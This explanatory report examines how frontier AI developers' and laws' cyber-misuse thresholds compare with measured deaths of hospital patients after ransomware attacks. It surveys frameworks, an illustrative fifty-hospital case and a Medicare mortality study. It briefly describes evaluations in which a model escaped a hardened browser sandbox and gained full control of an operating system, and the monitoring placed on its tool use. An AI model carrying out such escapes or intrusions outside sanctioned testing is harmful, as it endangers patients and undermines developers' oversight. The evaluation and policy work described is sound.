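# Setting Thresholds for AI Cyber Misuse from Evidence on Harm to Hospital Patients

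## How hospital cyberattacks and AI safety thresholds are connected

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which safeguards each risk from those models requires. The risks include cyber misuse, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful to criminals as well as defenders. Each framework sets thresholds at which the developer must add protections. Most cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, and few specify how many people would be harmed.

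Nobody has such a number for most kinds of cyberattack, but hospital ransomware is one of the few exceptions. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computer systems so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. After an attack on a hospital, researchers can compare what happened to its patients with the outcomes of similar patients at other times and in other places. Their results offer a way to check whether a threshold is set at a sensible level.

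### An attack inside a hospital

On 13 October 2021 ransomware shut down Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed public hospital in Israel that serves about 500,000 people. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024), written by the hospital's own doctors and managers, describes the attack. The attackers used a legitimate Microsoft encryption tool to lock the hospital's machines, and the hospital cut its internet connection to limit the damage. Staff could not log in, did not know which patients had appointments, and had no list of the patients on their wards.

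Without electronic records, doctors had no medical history for anyone who came in. Staff wrote on paper, and within two or three days they had Word documents to replace the usual admission and discharge forms. The laboratory ran only critical tests. Staff labelled the tubes by hand, carried them to the laboratory and got the results by telephone. The blood bank could not look up a returning patient's blood type, so doctors kept transfusions to a minimum. Staff could not view earlier scans, and they photographed new ones with smartphones so that someone could read them.

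Hillel Yaffe still had working telephones, but other hospitals have lost telephones, pagers and drug-dispensing machines in cyberattacks. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found these failures when they reviewed 59 published studies from 13 countries for *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. They also collected Reddit posts by patients and staff. During attacks, doses arrive late, and the risk of medication errors rises in intensive care, where computers normally do many of the dose calculations. Some staff wrote on Reddit that patients had died while nobody could reach a doctor, though such anonymous accounts are hard to check.

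A hospital in this state tries to take in fewer patients. It may declare ambulance diversion, a request that ambulances take patients to other hospitals, and it postpones care that can wait. At Hillel Yaffe, ambulance crews took patients with milder injuries elsewhere, and the hospital stopped all procedures that were not life-saving. Abbou and colleagues compared the weeks after the attack with the same weeks of 2019, to avoid using the pandemic year in between. Surgery fell from an average of 243 operations a week to 143, and the share of beds in use fell from 83 to 64 percent. Heart catheterisations, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart or its arteries, held steady at about 27 a week, which suggests that staff protected some urgent work. The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, the image archive in the second, the patient records in the fourth and email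 in the eighth.

Hospitals cause some of this downtime themselves when they shut down systems to contain an attack. When criminals broke into the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026, its managers shut down the network and staff on the wards switched from computers to binders and paper, according to a letter to staff from the centre's head (UMMC, 2026). The centre runs seven hospitals and 35 clinics, including the state's only top-level trauma centre. It closed the clinics and cancelled nearly all elective procedures (Siegler, 2026). County health departments that relied on its record system also switched to paper. The clinics reopened on 2 March after more than a week (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

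Hospital outages after cyber incidents vary widely in length. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hospital told staff to unplug every desktop computer on 26 October 2026 but diverted ambulances for only about two hours. All its systems were working again two days later. Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire detected a network disruption on 8 November. *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes cancelled operations and appointments there in the fourth week without full systems. EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reports that Cheshire Medical Center, which was also strained by the Monadnock incident, asked ambulance crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when that was safe. Neither New Mexico nor Monadnock has confirmed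 that ransomware was the cause, although a gang claimed the New Mexico attack. Any average of deaths per attack has to cover both a two-hour diversion and a disruption lasting into a fourth week, and it has to include patients at hospitals that were not attacked.

A computer failure injures patients through delay and missing information. Straw and colleagues describe two groups of patients at particular risk. People with a stroke, a cardiac arrest or a major injury can lose their chance of recovery in minutes or hours. Others, such as people with diabetes or cancer, depend on digital systems for their regular treatment and can decline fast when that treatment stops, so the attack itself may send them to the emergency department.

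### The trade in rented ransomware

Attackers don't have to write their own software, because they can rent it from criminal developers, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. One of the longer-lived examples is Medusa, which investigators first identified in June 2021. The US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the FBI and the US health department (HHS) updated a joint warning about it in August 2026. Medusa began as a closed group that ran every attack itself. According to the warning, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Medusa ransomware gang has hit over 500 organizations, CISA warns*, Medusa's developers have sold the service since at least early 2023 to affiliates, outsiders who use it to carry out attacks, and trust each affiliate according to experience and profitability. The victims come from health care, defence, manufacturing and several other sectors.

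Criminals known as access brokers specialise in breaking into networks, or finding a way in, and selling that access to others. According to the March 2025 version of the warning on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, the developers of Medusa ransomware have offered brokers between $100 and $1 million and handle ransom negotiations themselves. The developers and their affiliates use double extortion, which means they encrypt the victim's data and also threaten to publish a stolen copy, so a victim with good backups still has a reason to pay.

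Ransomware groups compete heavily in this market. Europol, the European Union's police agency, observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and reports that groups now add AI tools to their services to attract affiliates, according to the summary in eucrim's *IOCTA 2026*. The rental market complicates any estimate of what AI contributes, because people who lack the skills for an attack can already rent the tools. A model that helps a beginner encrypt a network may add little if the beginner could have rented Medusa, but one that finds ways into networks faster than access brokers do could add much more.

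It is unclear whether attackers choose hospitals deliberately. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) identified attacks on 163 of 4,531 US general hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The attacked hospitals had higher average revenue than the others, $361 million against $222 million, and were almost twice as likely to be major trauma centres. Their computer systems were about as sophisticated as other hospitals'. This pattern fits criminals who look for victims able to pay and desperate to reopen. But the data include only successful attacks, so the pattern could also reflect weaker defences at the hospitals that were hit.

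Other evidence suggests that attackers hit hospitals by chance. CISA, FBI and HHS call Medusa's targeting opportunistic. In October 2020 an employee of an American hospital network opened a personal email from a legitimate organisation that criminals had compromised, and the resulting malware infection encrypted more than 1,300 servers. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* concludes that the attackers were probably not targeting that institution in particular. If chance plays a large part, a general rise in ransomware would also increase attacks on hospitals, whether or not anyone set out to hurt patients. McGlave and colleagues report that nearly three quarters of the ransomware attacks on US hospitals in those years disrupted care in some way.

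### What a framework and a threshold do

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks in late 2023. More than a dozen other developers had followed by mid-2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks have an "if-then" form. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of ability, the developer must assess it more closely and strengthen its safeguards, and may have to hold the model back until those safeguards are good enough. Developers set the rule early so that they don't have to improvise once a dangerous ability appears or adopt heavy protections before they are needed.

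The stated level of ability is a capability threshold. A harm limit is instead a numerical maximum for acceptable additional human harm, either over a set period or in a single incident. Road safety uses both kinds of rule. A law that requires a special licence for motorcycles above a certain engine size works like a capability threshold, while a highway authority that rebuilds any junction with more than two deaths a year is applying a harm limit.

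Developers have a good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because they can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas deaths show up only afterwards. But test results mean little for safety until someone has worked out how many deaths go with each level of capability, as accident records make possible for motorcycle engine sizes. That work has hardly started for AI and cyberattacks.

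Three more terms describe what lies between a model's ability and the harm that follows.

**Uplift** is how much the use of AI increases the number of attackers, their speed, their success or the damage they do. If a cyclist covers 15 kilometres in an hour on an ordinary bicycle and 22 on an electric one, the motor's uplift is the extra seven kilometres.

The **baseline** is the expected number of attacks, and the expected harm, without AI assistance. For example, if an ice-cream seller puts up a poster on the first hot Saturday of the year and sells 100 cones, the baseline is the number of cones the seller would have sold that day without the poster. Using sales from the previous, rainy week as the baseline would wrongly attribute to the poster any extra sales caused by the hot weather.

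A **release condition** is a rule about who can use a model and how. A developer can restrict a model to vetted customers, offer it to the public through a service that the developer monitors, or publish the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are published, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot take it back. The same ability may lead to very different amounts of harm under each release condition.

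Developers disagree about the baseline for measuring the risk a new model adds. Some fix it at a past date, which keeps the standard steady but may restrict a careful company while its rivals go ahead. Others measure only what the model adds to the tools already available, including other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this method permits "risk creep". For example, if ten successive models each raise the harm from cyberattacks by 3 percent over the level left by the previous one, total harm rises by about 34 percent, but each developer measures an increase of only 3 percent.

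### The missing number

Frameworks are meant to address severe harm, but developers have no shared quantitative definition of it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that their risk estimates are mostly qualitative. The numbers they do give often come from experts, who have no historical record to draw on. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, can often start from past component failure rates.

Researchers have begun to measure how ransomware attacks on hospitals harm patients. One study in the review by Straw and colleagues found that in-hospital mortality, the share of admitted patients who die before discharge, rose by 34 to 38 percent while systems were down. Such estimates are scarce, and 40 of the 59 studies in the review were qualitative. The reviewers say their material shows which harms recur but not how frequent or large they are. They also suspect that harms are undercounted, because staff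 normally report accidents through the computers that the attack has disabled. The numbers needed to set a threshold therefore come from a small part of the literature.

Turning those numbers into a threshold takes several steps. The first is to establish what current frameworks and laws count as severe. The next is to measure deaths among patients in the attacked hospital and among those whom ambulances take elsewhere. These measurements give an estimate of deaths per attack, but attacks that disable many hospitals at once need separate treatment. The step after that is to estimate the uplift from AI over the baseline. A harm limit can become a trigger, a measurable condition that brings safeguards into force, only after these steps. The trigger still needs checking against real incidents.

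Hospital deaths are only one part of the harm that cyberattacks cause, but they can be used to calibrate a threshold. If a rule would tolerate an ability that demonstrably kills many patients, the rule is too loose. Other harms don't appear in hospital death figures. Ransomware attacks on US health care exposed the personal health information of 42 million patients between 2016 and 2021, according to a count cited by McGlave and colleagues. In Finland, a criminal stole psychotherapy notes and blackmailed the patients, which Straw and colleagues link to one suicide outside hospital. The cyber sections of the frameworks also cover attacks that hit several essential services at once and cause large economic damage. A threshold that fits the hospital figures could still be too loose for those attacks, so they need separate estimates.

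## What current frameworks and laws count as severe cyber harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to "thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". OpenAI set the bar high on purpose, to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The dollar figure is very large even for cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the global cost of cybercrime, including spending on defence, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

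OpenAI uses this definition to choose which kinds of risk to track. Its cyber thresholds don't include a number of deaths or a dollar amount, and neither do those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Six developers' cyber thresholds

In the table below, a zero-day is a software flaw its makers don't yet know about, an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break in, and a hardened system is one with strong defences. Developers revise these policies often, so each row has a date or version. The wording for Amazon and Microsoft comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which covers the Forum's member companies as of January 2026.

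| Developer and level | What meets the threshold | Basis | Deaths or dollars | Comparison without AI | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Capability | None | None | April 2025, in use in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and runs novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Capability | None | None | As above |
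| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift and outcome | None | Yes, harm without generative AI | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | 3.0, February 2026 |
| Meta | The model substantially contributes to an attack, or to mass fraud, that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | Outcome | None | Yes, cost and time without frontier AI | 2 |
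| Amazon | The model lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Uplift | None | Partly: other public research and tools | January 2026 |
| Microsoft, High | The model gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Uplift | None | Implied by "uplift" | January 2026 |
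| Microsoft, Critical | The model helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or lets experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Uplift and capability | None | Implied by "uplift" | January 2026 |

The Forum classifies the Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft thresholds as capability thresholds, but all three depend on uplift. A developer therefore needs some idea of the baseline to apply them.

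OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, but its cyber thresholds have no such baseline. OpenAI makes a similar comparison for cyberattacks only at an earlier stage, when it decides which kinds of risk to track. A risk qualifies only if existing tools could not already produce the outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same people. OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example of a reference year. Meta applies almost the same test without naming a year.

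Criminals were already shutting down hospitals with ransomware by 2021, as they did at Hillel Yaffe that October. Measured against a 2021 reference year, one more such attack is therefore not a new outcome, however much a model contributed to it. A large increase in the number of attacks could still qualify, because the test includes scale.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The company still applied the 2025 thresholds the next month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

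In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, describes attacks that could produce them, and tests whether a model would substantially contribute to one of those attacks. If it would, Meta must reduce the risk before it deploys the model. The framework is the second version of Meta's policy. Under the first version, the attack had to defeat a company network that followed best practice, such as one with every software update installed. The second requires only security that is "typical for that class of environment", and Meta names ransom as one of the possible goals. An attack on a hospital with a few outdated machines probably counts under the second version but not the first.

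Anthropic had an unfinished cyber category until February 2026. It described a model that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but Anthropic said the exact threshold and the safeguards were not yet clear. The Forum nevertheless lists that description as Anthropic's threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the category, as Anterola and colleagues point out, although the company still tests its models for cyber ability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists policy changes that include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyber.

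### Numbers in the law

American lawmakers have been more willing than developers to specify numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which it defines by casualties and cost. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same figures. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a separate Code of Practice describes how they can comply with the Act.

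| Law | Deaths or injuries | Dollars | Counted over | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | Death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident | None |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | A single incident | None |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Serious harm to property, no figure | Each incident | None |
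| EU Code of Practice, cyber offence | No figure | No figure | No period | Implied: lower barriers or greater impact |

Both American laws use a causal test of whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. This test doesn't require anyone to estimate how many people would have died without AI.

For a cyberattack to qualify, California's definition also requires that the model carry it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The only other conduct it covers is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, certain serious crimes that a model commits without such oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. If a ransomware gang asks a model how to get past a hospital's defences and then runs the attack itself, that attack is not, on a plain reading, a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even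 if 60 patients die.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these laws. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. This is narrower than California's wording, which also counts serious injuries. A stroke patient who survives but can no longer speak because the scanner was down could count towards California's 50 but not OpenAI's.

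OpenAI now has two very different definitions of severe harm. One refers to "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which means at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, while the governance document uses 50 people and $1 billion. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, since one serves legal duties and the other its own practice. Yet the cyber thresholds in the two documents are nearly the same. The top tier of the governance framework repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, and the middle tier contains the High threshold with a reference to uplift for small organisations. OpenAI made its definition of severe harm at least 40 times stricter without lowering the level of ability that calls for safeguards, so that level evidently does not come from a calculation of deaths.

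The EU Code of Practice has no casualty figure for cyber risk. It covers models that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering the barriers for attackers, and leaves each developer to set its own risk tiers. Under the AI Act, a single death is enough to count as a serious incident. But the Act requires developers to report such incidents after they happen, while a threshold is supposed to bring in safeguards beforehand.

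### One hospital, then fifty

Suppose attackers use an AI model to help lock one hospital's computers for three weeks, and two more patients die than otherwise would have. Then suppose the same thing happens at fifty unconnected hospitals in a year, causing 100 excess deaths in total. The figure of two deaths per attack is illustrative.

One such attack, with two deaths, is far too small to qualify under the American laws, even if the model ran it without human oversight. It would have to kill more than 25 times as many people to pass the limit of 50, unless many other patients were seriously injured. The fifty attacks together kill 100 people, but none of them qualifies because each is a separate incident.

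The dollar figures give the same result. The attacked hospitals in McGlave and colleagues' data had an average revenue of $361 million a year. A hospital of that size would lose about $21 million if all its income stopped for three weeks, which is about 2 percent of the $1 billion limit. Fifty such attacks would cause losses just over the limit, but only if the losses were counted together. Lost income may not even count as loss of property.

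If the attackers instead reach all fifty hospitals at once through a shared software supplier, a court could treat the attack as one incident with 100 deaths. That would be over the limit, even though the total number of deaths is the same.

Under the EU's AI Act, each of the 50 attacks may be a serious incident on its own, because the definition covers harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly". But excess deaths are a difference between two death rates, so the hospital may be unable to identify which two patients would have lived without the attack. It is also unclear whether an AI system has had an "incident or malfunctioning" when it worked as designed and the user was a criminal.

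Neither version of the case comes close to severe harm as the *Preparedness Framework* defines it. At two deaths per attack, it would take about 1,000 attacks to reach 2,000 deaths. OpenAI does not say over what period it counts deaths, so it is unclear whether they must come from one event, one year or a model's whole time in use.

The developers' thresholds lead to different answers:

- **Google DeepMind** counts expected harm, which adds up across attacks, so the fifty can count together. It subtracts what would have happened without generative AI. If 30 of the fifty attacks would have taken place anyway, the other 20 account for 40 deaths. Nobody outside the company can say whether 40 deaths is "severe scale".
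- **Meta** has the same problem with "large-scale casualties". Two deaths hardly qualify, and 100 might.
- **Microsoft's** High threshold could cover even the first attack, if the model gave meaningful help to someone of low or medium skill, because a hospital is critical infrastructure and a three-week shutdown is highly disruptive.
- **Amazon's** threshold depends on finding new flaws. Fifty attacks by criminals who bought stolen passwords would not meet it.
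- **OpenAI's** High threshold depends on whether the model automated the work, and the number of deaths has no bearing on it.
- **Anthropic**, without a cyber threshold, has nothing to apply to either case.

Expected harm over a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from each success. A limit on single incidents applies only to the last factor, while a limit on yearly totals applies to the product of all three. If 500 attempts a year succeed one time in ten and each success kills two patients, the yearly total is 100 deaths. A model that doubles the number of attempts raises the total to 200, but each successful attack still kills two patients.

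AI may well mostly affect the first two. In their main calculation, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases the number of attacks and, for some kinds of attacker, the chance of success, while the harm from each successful attack stays the same. They chose these values to illustrate the method, not as evidence of AI's actual effects. If the values are roughly right, though, AI could multiply hospital deaths without making the typical attack more harmful. A single-incident limit would reflect only the greater chance that one of the extra attacks would be exceptionally deadly.

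Ordinary cybercrime already consists mostly of small losses. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, figures that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. The average reported loss was about $19,000 per complaint, so a billion-dollar limit on single incidents would miss almost all of these crimes.

A yearly limit also has problems. Someone has to estimate how many of the deaths would have happened without AI, and several developers' models may have helped with the same attacks. A single-incident limit avoids much of these problems, which may be part of its appeal to legislators.

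### How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model meets a typical cyber threshold if it greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can complete a whole attack without human help. The Forum accepts that a threshold stated as a likelihood or severity of harm would measure risk more directly. But such thresholds are hard to use reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain.

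No single test decides the matter. Developers combine several kinds of evidence:

- hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, known as capture-the-flag exercises
- cyber ranges, simulated networks on which the model attempts an attack with several stages
- standard sets of questions and tasks
- probing by security experts
- controlled trials that compare people who have AI help with people who don't

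Developers often run such tests before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. The Forum recommends checking whether a model is significantly better than existing resources at five tasks: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining deeper access inside a network, and attacking a hardened target by itself. It says nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough.

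The tests have known weaknesses. A model may have seen the published solution to a puzzle during training. Cyber ranges often have no defenders, so a high score may overstate what the model could do against a real security team. The controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift, but they measure how well people perform security tasks, and estimating harm to patients from those results requires a further calculation.

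OpenAI's decision on Astra is an example of this process. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that the model might have reached the Critical level, and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. All 20 had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on the new test than OpenAI's previous model, and it found and used two zero-days while taking it.

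Security experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from all these results that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September with stronger safeguards.

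This is good evidence that Astra can do what the threshold describes. It doesn't show how many hospitals attackers could shut down with the model, or for how long, and the threshold doesn't require OpenAI to find out. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss an ability, but gives no information about the harm the ability would cause.

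### What assessors found missing

Anterola and colleagues' strongest objection is that outsiders cannot check the thresholds. Developers often rely on their own unpublished tests, so a third party cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether two companies' thresholds are equally strict. A company with a loose threshold can claim the same safety commitments as a stricter rival and release its models sooner, which puts pressure on the rival to loosen its own threshold.

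The thresholds also differ from each other. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, which requires additional expected harm on top of the ability. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The gaps extend beyond cyber. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

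The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, concedes several gaps in the frameworks. They describe the amount of help that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", without agreed definitions of these words. Most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and leave out the most capable groups, who could do the most harm. Developers also have no agreed way to compare a small amount of help for many novices with a large amount of help for a single attacker. This comparison matters in the case of the fifty hospitals, where the harm comes from many modest attacks.

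*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique, calls the 2025 version's High threshold vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. It objects that the High threshold requires automation, although AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it automates anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later describes the High level more broadly, including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that advised a ransomware gang could meet that description, but the formal threshold still refers to automation.

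The same critic is fairly relaxed about cyber misuse as a whole, arguing that if a developer offers a model only through its own service, small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for a tightly monitored service, but it fails for published weights, which the developer can't withdraw. Fifty hospital attacks spread over a year could also look like unrelated crimes, so the developer would get an early warning only if investigators traced several of them to the same model.

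## Deaths among patients already in an attacked hospital

The case of the fifty hospitals assumed two deaths per attack for illustration. The strongest measured evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay of the University of Minnesota, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in February 2026. It found that patients already on the wards when a ransomware attack began were more likely to die before discharge. A 2023 working paper with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) gave lower estimates, which press reports repeated at the time.

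The researchers had reason to doubt that they would find any deaths from the attacks. The working paper cites a large literature on overtreatment in American hospitals, which suggests that a week with fewer scans and procedures might do patients little harm.

### The attacks and the patient records

The team first identified which hospitals were attacked, and when. They built a database called THREAT from the records of HackNotice, a company that monitors cyberattacks, and from the breach reports that American health care providers must file with the health department. They then searched news coverage for signs of disruption. The database lists 374 attacks on health care providers from 2016 to 2021, of which 74 hit hospitals. Because several attacks hit more than one hospital, the 74 attacks affected 163 hospitals, which McGlave and colleagues compared with other hospitals.

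McGlave and colleagues think the database probably misses few attacks on hospitals. It would miss an attack only if the attack was reported neither in the news nor to the health department, which is more likely for a small medical practice than for a hospital.

The patient data come from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. The researchers used every claim from traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals directly. A claim records the dates a patient entered and left the hospital and whether the patient left alive. A separate Medicare file gives dates of death, so the researchers could also see who died after going home.

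### Comparing four groups of patients

Comparing deaths before and during an attack would be misleading, because the attack changes which patients come in. According to the working paper, attacked hospitals received 26 percent fewer emergency patients by ambulance in the first week. The share of inpatients with a heart attack, stroke or sepsis fell by 1.7 percentage points, from 14.8 percent. If the sickest patients go elsewhere, the death rate among new patients can fall even as their care gets worse.

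The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in the hospital on the day it discovered the attack. They had arrived before anyone knew of it, so no ambulance crew or admitting doctor had selected them with the attack in mind.

Long-stay patients are overrepresented among the people in a hospital on any given day, because someone who stays 20 days is ten times as likely to be there on a particular date as someone who stays two. They are also usually sicker, so patients already in a hospital when an attack begins would normally have a higher death rate than its patients overall, even without the attack.

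A method called difference-in-differences deals with this. It takes the gap between two groups of patients at the attacked hospitals and subtracts the same gap at hospitals without an attack. The table below shows the calculation with invented death rates, in percent.

| | Stay ended before the attack date | Still in hospital on that date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked hospitals | 3.4 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
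| Comparison hospitals | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

The comparison hospitals had no attack, so their gap of 2.8 points is how much more often long-stay patients die in ordinary conditions. The gap at the attacked hospitals is 4.0 points, which makes the estimated effect of the attack 1.2 points. Directly comparing the two groups of long-stay patients would give 1.6 points, which is too high because the attacked hospitals in this example already had a death rate 0.4 points higher.

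The researchers make the same comparison with a regression, a statistical model that can also adjust for differences between patients. In simplified form it is:

death = hospital + date + a × present + b × attacked + c × (present × attacked) + patient characteristics

"Present" equals 1 for patients who were still in hospital on the attack date, and "attacked" equals 1 for patients at an attacked hospital. Their product is 1 only for patients who meet both conditions, so c is the effect of the attack. The patient characteristics include age, sex, race, number of chronic illnesses, intensive care and treatment complexity. The sample contains only patients admitted in the five weeks before the attack.

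The estimate is valid only if the two gaps would have been equal without the attack. Nobody can observe that directly, so the choice of comparison hospitals is important. The article uses two sets:

- **Matched hospitals** are in the same state as the attacked hospital but in a different referral region, one of 306 areas into which researchers divide the US hospital market. Leaving out the attacked hospital's own region keeps out neighbours that may have taken in its patients.
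- **Later-attacked hospitals** suffered an attack of their own at least five weeks afterwards. They probably share whatever makes a hospital attractive or vulnerable to criminals.

In the appendix to their article, Neprash and colleagues compare 148 attacked hospitals with 873 matched ones, and the matching is imperfect. The attacked hospitals were larger, and their in-hospital mortality in 2019 was 3.1 percent, compared with 2.7 percent at the matched hospitals. The method removes such differences if they are constant, but it would fail if attackers tended to strike when a hospital was already getting worse. The researchers tested ten characteristics, including the previous week's death rate and number of admissions, and none predicted when an attack would come. With so few hospitals, though, the test could miss a modest pattern.

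### The published estimates

Attacked hospitals treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The working paper estimates that the average attacked hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66 percent of its yearly total. A complete three-week shutdown would cost far more, about $21 million, but most attacks leave much of the hospital running.

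The table shows the main results on deaths in both versions. The standard error, in brackets, measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance.

| | 2023 working paper | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in in-hospital mortality, compared with unattacked hospitals in the same state | 0.77 points (0.42) on 3.72 percent | 1.27 points (0.44) on 3.74 percent |
| Rise compared with later-attacked hospitals | 1.23 points (0.47) on 3.38 percent | 1.40 points (0.45) on 3.64 percent |
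| Relative increase | 20.7 or 36 percent | 34 or 38 percent |
| Estimated Medicare deaths, 2016 to 2021 | 42 to 67 | 69 to 76 |

The appendix also shows that sicker patients at the attacked hospitals are unlikely to explain the result. Before adjustment, patients at the matched hospitals who were present on the attack date died 2.77 percentage points more often than those whose stays had already ended. Adjusting fully for measured patient characteristics removes that gap but hardly changes the estimated effect of the attack, which is 1.18 points without adjustment and 1.27 with it.

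Adjusting for aspects of care that an attack could alter, such as intensive care and treatment complexity, might distort the estimate, but leaving them out lowers it only to 1.19 points.

The increase of 1.27 percentage points is safer to use than the relative increase of 34 percent. The relative figure divides the effect by the average death rate in the study, but patients still in hospital on the attack date already had a higher-than-average risk of dying. The unadjusted figures suggest that roughly 6 percent of them would have died without the attack, so for them 1.27 points is an increase of about a fifth. Multiplying a hospital's long-stay death rate by 1.34 would therefore overstate the harm.

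The working paper describes the effect as comparable to that of nursing strikes, which is plausible because both reduce a hospital's capacity to care for patients it has already admitted. Evidence from other countries is weaker. English hospitals affected by WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, had a higher mortality index that year, according to *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*. However, a yearly index cannot separate the effect of a short disruption from lasting differences between the hospitals.

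### Why the death toll rose between versions

In October 2023, the estimate was 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients. Neprash warned at the time that the findings were still in peer review and could change (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023). SecureWorld (2024) later repeated that range, but the published estimate is 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month, according to a review by Straw and colleagues.

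The number of patients at risk hardly changed between versions, so the higher death toll comes from a higher estimated risk per patient. Dividing deaths by the estimated effect gives about 5,450 patients for both of the working paper's estimates (42 deaths at 0.77 percentage points and 67 at 1.23) and about 5,430 for the published figures.

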